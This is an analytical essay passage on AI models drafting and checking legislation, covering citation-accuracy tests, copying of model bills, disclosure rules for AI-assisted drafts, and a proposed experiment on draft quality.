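*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested whether models could follow the main American manual for legal citations. It reports that 60.2 per cent of their citations to printed federal statutes and 46.6 per cent of those to state statutes were correct. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 took the qualifying examination for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners praised the models' style, but every model scored zero on legal provisions in the written test, and some cited statutes that did not exist. Developers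 have since released much stronger models, so the error rates in these two tests are not good estimates for current ones. However, the Romanian test also found fluent writing with unreliable references.

Human drafters make mistakes too, so a fair test compares AI with them. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes one such test, on 30 contract-drafting tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced reliable work on 22 tasks (73.3 per cent) and the best lawyer on 21 (70 per cent), so the two were level. This result may not carry over to legislation, because contracts bind only the parties who sign them and lawyers have many near-identical examples to work from. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) also describes models as impressive at private legal documents but limited at drafting law.

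Models may be more useful for checking laws than for writing them. Stokel-Walker reports that an AI tool built by a member of the public in Estonia flagged mistakes in legislation that let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, then encouraged parliament to consider using such tools. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect models to be good at this kind of consistency check, such as noticing that a long insurance bill repeats a list of disasters but omits one of them in one place. They note that four badly chosen words in the Affordable Care Act nearly caused more than 7 million Americans to lose their health cover in 2015.

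How officials use a model also affects the results. In the New Zealand trial, summaries were far more accurate when the model worked on a few clauses at a time than when it received a whole bill. But the model may miss a conflict between section 3 and section 40 if it never receives both. In *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting*, Beutel and Nicewick report their pilot on a bill to reform US defence procurement, in which the model gave no warnings about what it did not know. They thought this might be a worse problem than its missing sources.

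### From imitation to learning

AI models could improve copied laws by making it easier to learn from other countries. A ministry could ask a model for a table of twelve countries' rules on children's data, listing the deadline, penalty and exemptions in each. It could then ask for any published evaluations of those rules and a draft that fits its own consumer law. Few ministries would otherwise have the resources to do that much research for a minor bill.

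In the earlier hospital example, a search tool could improve policy by stopping the ministry from copying a reform. The ministry adopted the reform, which cost €50, because five countries had each saved €80 per resident. If the tool also finds five countries that saved only €10 each, and the ministry's initial guess of €20 still counts as much as four countries' results, the estimate becomes (4 × 20 + 5 × 80 + 5 × 10) / 14, or about €38. That is less than the reform costs, so the ministry turns it down.

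That works only if the failures are on record and the tool finds them. Governments advertise successful reforms more readily than unsuccessful ones, so a thorough search of published material could still return mostly successes. Officials must also want the evidence. When DellaVigna and colleagues followed up trials in American cities, the strength of the results affected adoption much less than whether the city already sent a similar letter.

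There is little evidence that models adapt policies well to a particular country. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. The prompt named the country, its total budget and its main problems. On average the models gave pensions 15.3 per cent of Spain's budget and 14.1 per cent of Germany's, while European governments typically spend 40 to 45 per cent on them. The models gave housing about four times its real share. Only Claude changed its allocation substantially between the countries, giving pensions 25.6 per cent in Spain and 19.7 per cent in Germany.

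A finance minister could not have used any of these budgets, since pensions are a legal commitment to people who have already retired. But the prompt described Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment, so the models may have treated it as a request for new priorities. Developers had also replaced several of these models with stronger ones by the time the experiment ran in April 2026. The result is a warning about using a model that has only a short description of a country. It is weaker evidence about a model working from the country's statutes and accounts.

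Ricaud and Galushko found a similar limit in their constitutions. Most clauses combined familiar human rights with technical features of AI. The models extended existing ideas to the new community but did not work through what would have to change. For instance, they treated an agent's ability to modify itself much like human learning. Ricaud and Galushko compare this recombination to legal transplants, which also move a familiar rule into a new setting.

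Combining the best clauses from many countries is risky because the clauses can interact. Indiana's 2015 religious freedom law caused trouble because a provision from South Carolina and one from Texas together had effects that neither had alone. The number of pairs of source laws to check grows from one when a draft borrows from two laws to 15 when it borrows from six. AI models make such drafts easy to assemble, but somebody still has to check how the provisions interact.

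If Jansa is right that tailored laws do better than copied ones because negotiation brings in the people who will apply them, a well-adapted AI draft that nobody has discussed would do little better than a copy. It might even do harm by making discussion seem unnecessary. But small legislatures would often have pasted in a foreign text with little discussion anyway, and for them a draft that at least fits local law would probably be an improvement.

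### Rewording that hides a draft's source

An AI model can reword a clause while keeping every rule in it. The search that found 10,000 copied bills in American legislatures looked for near-verbatim text and would miss such a clause. Methods that compare meaning might catch it, but a match in meaning is weaker evidence of copying.

Rewording would also remove the best clues to who copied whom, such as the typographical errors that spread with California's fair trade law. A model asked to tidy up the text would probably correct them.

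If laws become less similar after 2023, legislatures may be copying less, or they may be copying as much as before and rewording more. If laws become more similar, legislatures may be copying more, or language models may be giving the same default phrases to drafters who have never seen each other's bills. Researchers comparing laws from before and after language models became common therefore need other evidence, such as interviews or drafting files.

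An interest group that now sends one model bill to 50 legislatures could use AI to send 50 versions, each in the local style and with the correct local references. These might be technically better laws, with fewer errors like the wrong federal citation that a Missouri bill copied from an ALEC model. But journalists and opponents would find it harder to show that one organisation was behind all of them. About half of the sponsors in the 2019 investigation knew they had put their names to a model bill, and a reworded one would be even harder to recognise.

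AI tools could also weaken interest groups. Sanders and Schneier note that lobbyists gain influence by offering free research and drafting to legislators who have little of either, and AI can provide similar help at low cost. They argue that the risks of AI-written law are not dramatically different from those of human lobbying. This is reasonable for bias in the text, but influence is easier to trace when legislators copy a model bill, because the wording is evidence of its source. No study seems to have measured whether interest groups already use AI to disguise their drafts, and successful disguises would be hard to detect.

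### Disclosure and review rules

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 guidelines ask parliaments that label AI-assisted documents to name the tool and its version. The organisation also advises members of parliament to communicate clearly about when and how they use AI. The British government's framework for generative AI asks officials to signpost content they created with it and to label that content where possible. Neither the Union's guidance nor the British framework is mandatory, which fits the lack of disclosure that Suvanto and colleagues found.

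Politicians have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, because nearly half of British respondents in a survey cited by Suvanto and colleagues did not support members of parliament using AI assistants. Members who follow the guidelines may therefore lose support that members who ignore them keep. Enforcing the guidelines with detection software would be risky, because false accusations could damage reputations and a determined writer can rework a text to make detection less reliable.

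Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the British Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that there should be rules on what officials declare, when and how. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, wants systems that let auditors establish who did what and when. Courts in the United States may apply some pressure. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that judges can strike down a regulation if an agency cuts corners on required procedures, which could happen when officials rely too heavily on AI. His warning applies to agencies, since legislatures largely set their own procedures.

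A label on an AI-drafted bill would reveal copying better if it named the texts that went into the draft and whoever supplied them. A label with only the tool and its version would show that a legislator had used a chatbot, but not that the request began with an interest group's bill or a foreign statute. The same labeling rule could cover drafts that people copied by hand, which would remove some of the incentive to hide AI use in particular.

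Disclosure helps only if someone then checks the text. South Dakota checks every bill, but the US House does not. Requiring full review of every AI-assisted bill would take money for reviewers, since the House office's lawyers reportedly already spend longer repairing AI drafts than they would spend writing their own.

### An experiment on quality

Researchers could measure the effect on quality by having legislative counsel draft the same borrowed law under different conditions. Each drafter would receive a foreign statute, written instructions from an imaginary sponsor and the same amount of time. The researchers would randomly assign drafters to three groups. One group would work without AI, another would use a language model given only the foreign statute, and the third would use a model given several countries' versions, published evaluations and the relevant domestic laws.

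Lawyers from the adopting country would then apply each draft, without knowing how it was produced, to 20 hypothetical cases, such as a 15-year-old who uses a parent's account. The main measure would be the share of cases that the draft settled as the sponsor intended. The lawyers would also count invented references and conflicts with existing law. *CrossLex* (2026) is a starting point for choosing the laws, because it matches 55 legal problems across China, California and Germany and records how each system resolves them.

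Suppose unaided drafters get 70 per cent of cases right, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 80 per cent. If the results were independent, each group would need about 290 cases. But one bad definition can cause errors in several cases. With 20 cases per draft and a correlation of 0.2 between results within a draft, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, to about 1,400 cases. That means 70 drafts in each of the three groups, or 210 in total, which is feasible if several countries take part.

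Comparing these drafts within each group would show whether models make laws more alike in their wording and, separately, in how they settle the cases. Giving the same task to drafters in countries with different languages and legal traditions would show whether the models' drafts lean towards American or European rules. Running the drafts through text-matching software would show how often it missed a source the drafter was known to have used.

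Invented cases can't show whether a law works once people have to live under it. To test that, researchers could adapt the Brazilian experiment with mayors, since towns are numerous and pass their own ordinances. They would offer every participating town the same model ordinance, for instance on recycling or unpaid property tax. Some towns, chosen at random, would also receive an AI tool to adapt it, and others would receive help holding a meeting with the officials who would enforce it. A year or two later, the researchers would compare recycling rates or tax payments across all the invited towns, whether or not they had passed the ordinance. If Jansa is right that negotiation is what makes tailored laws work, the towns that held meetings should do better than those that received only the tool.
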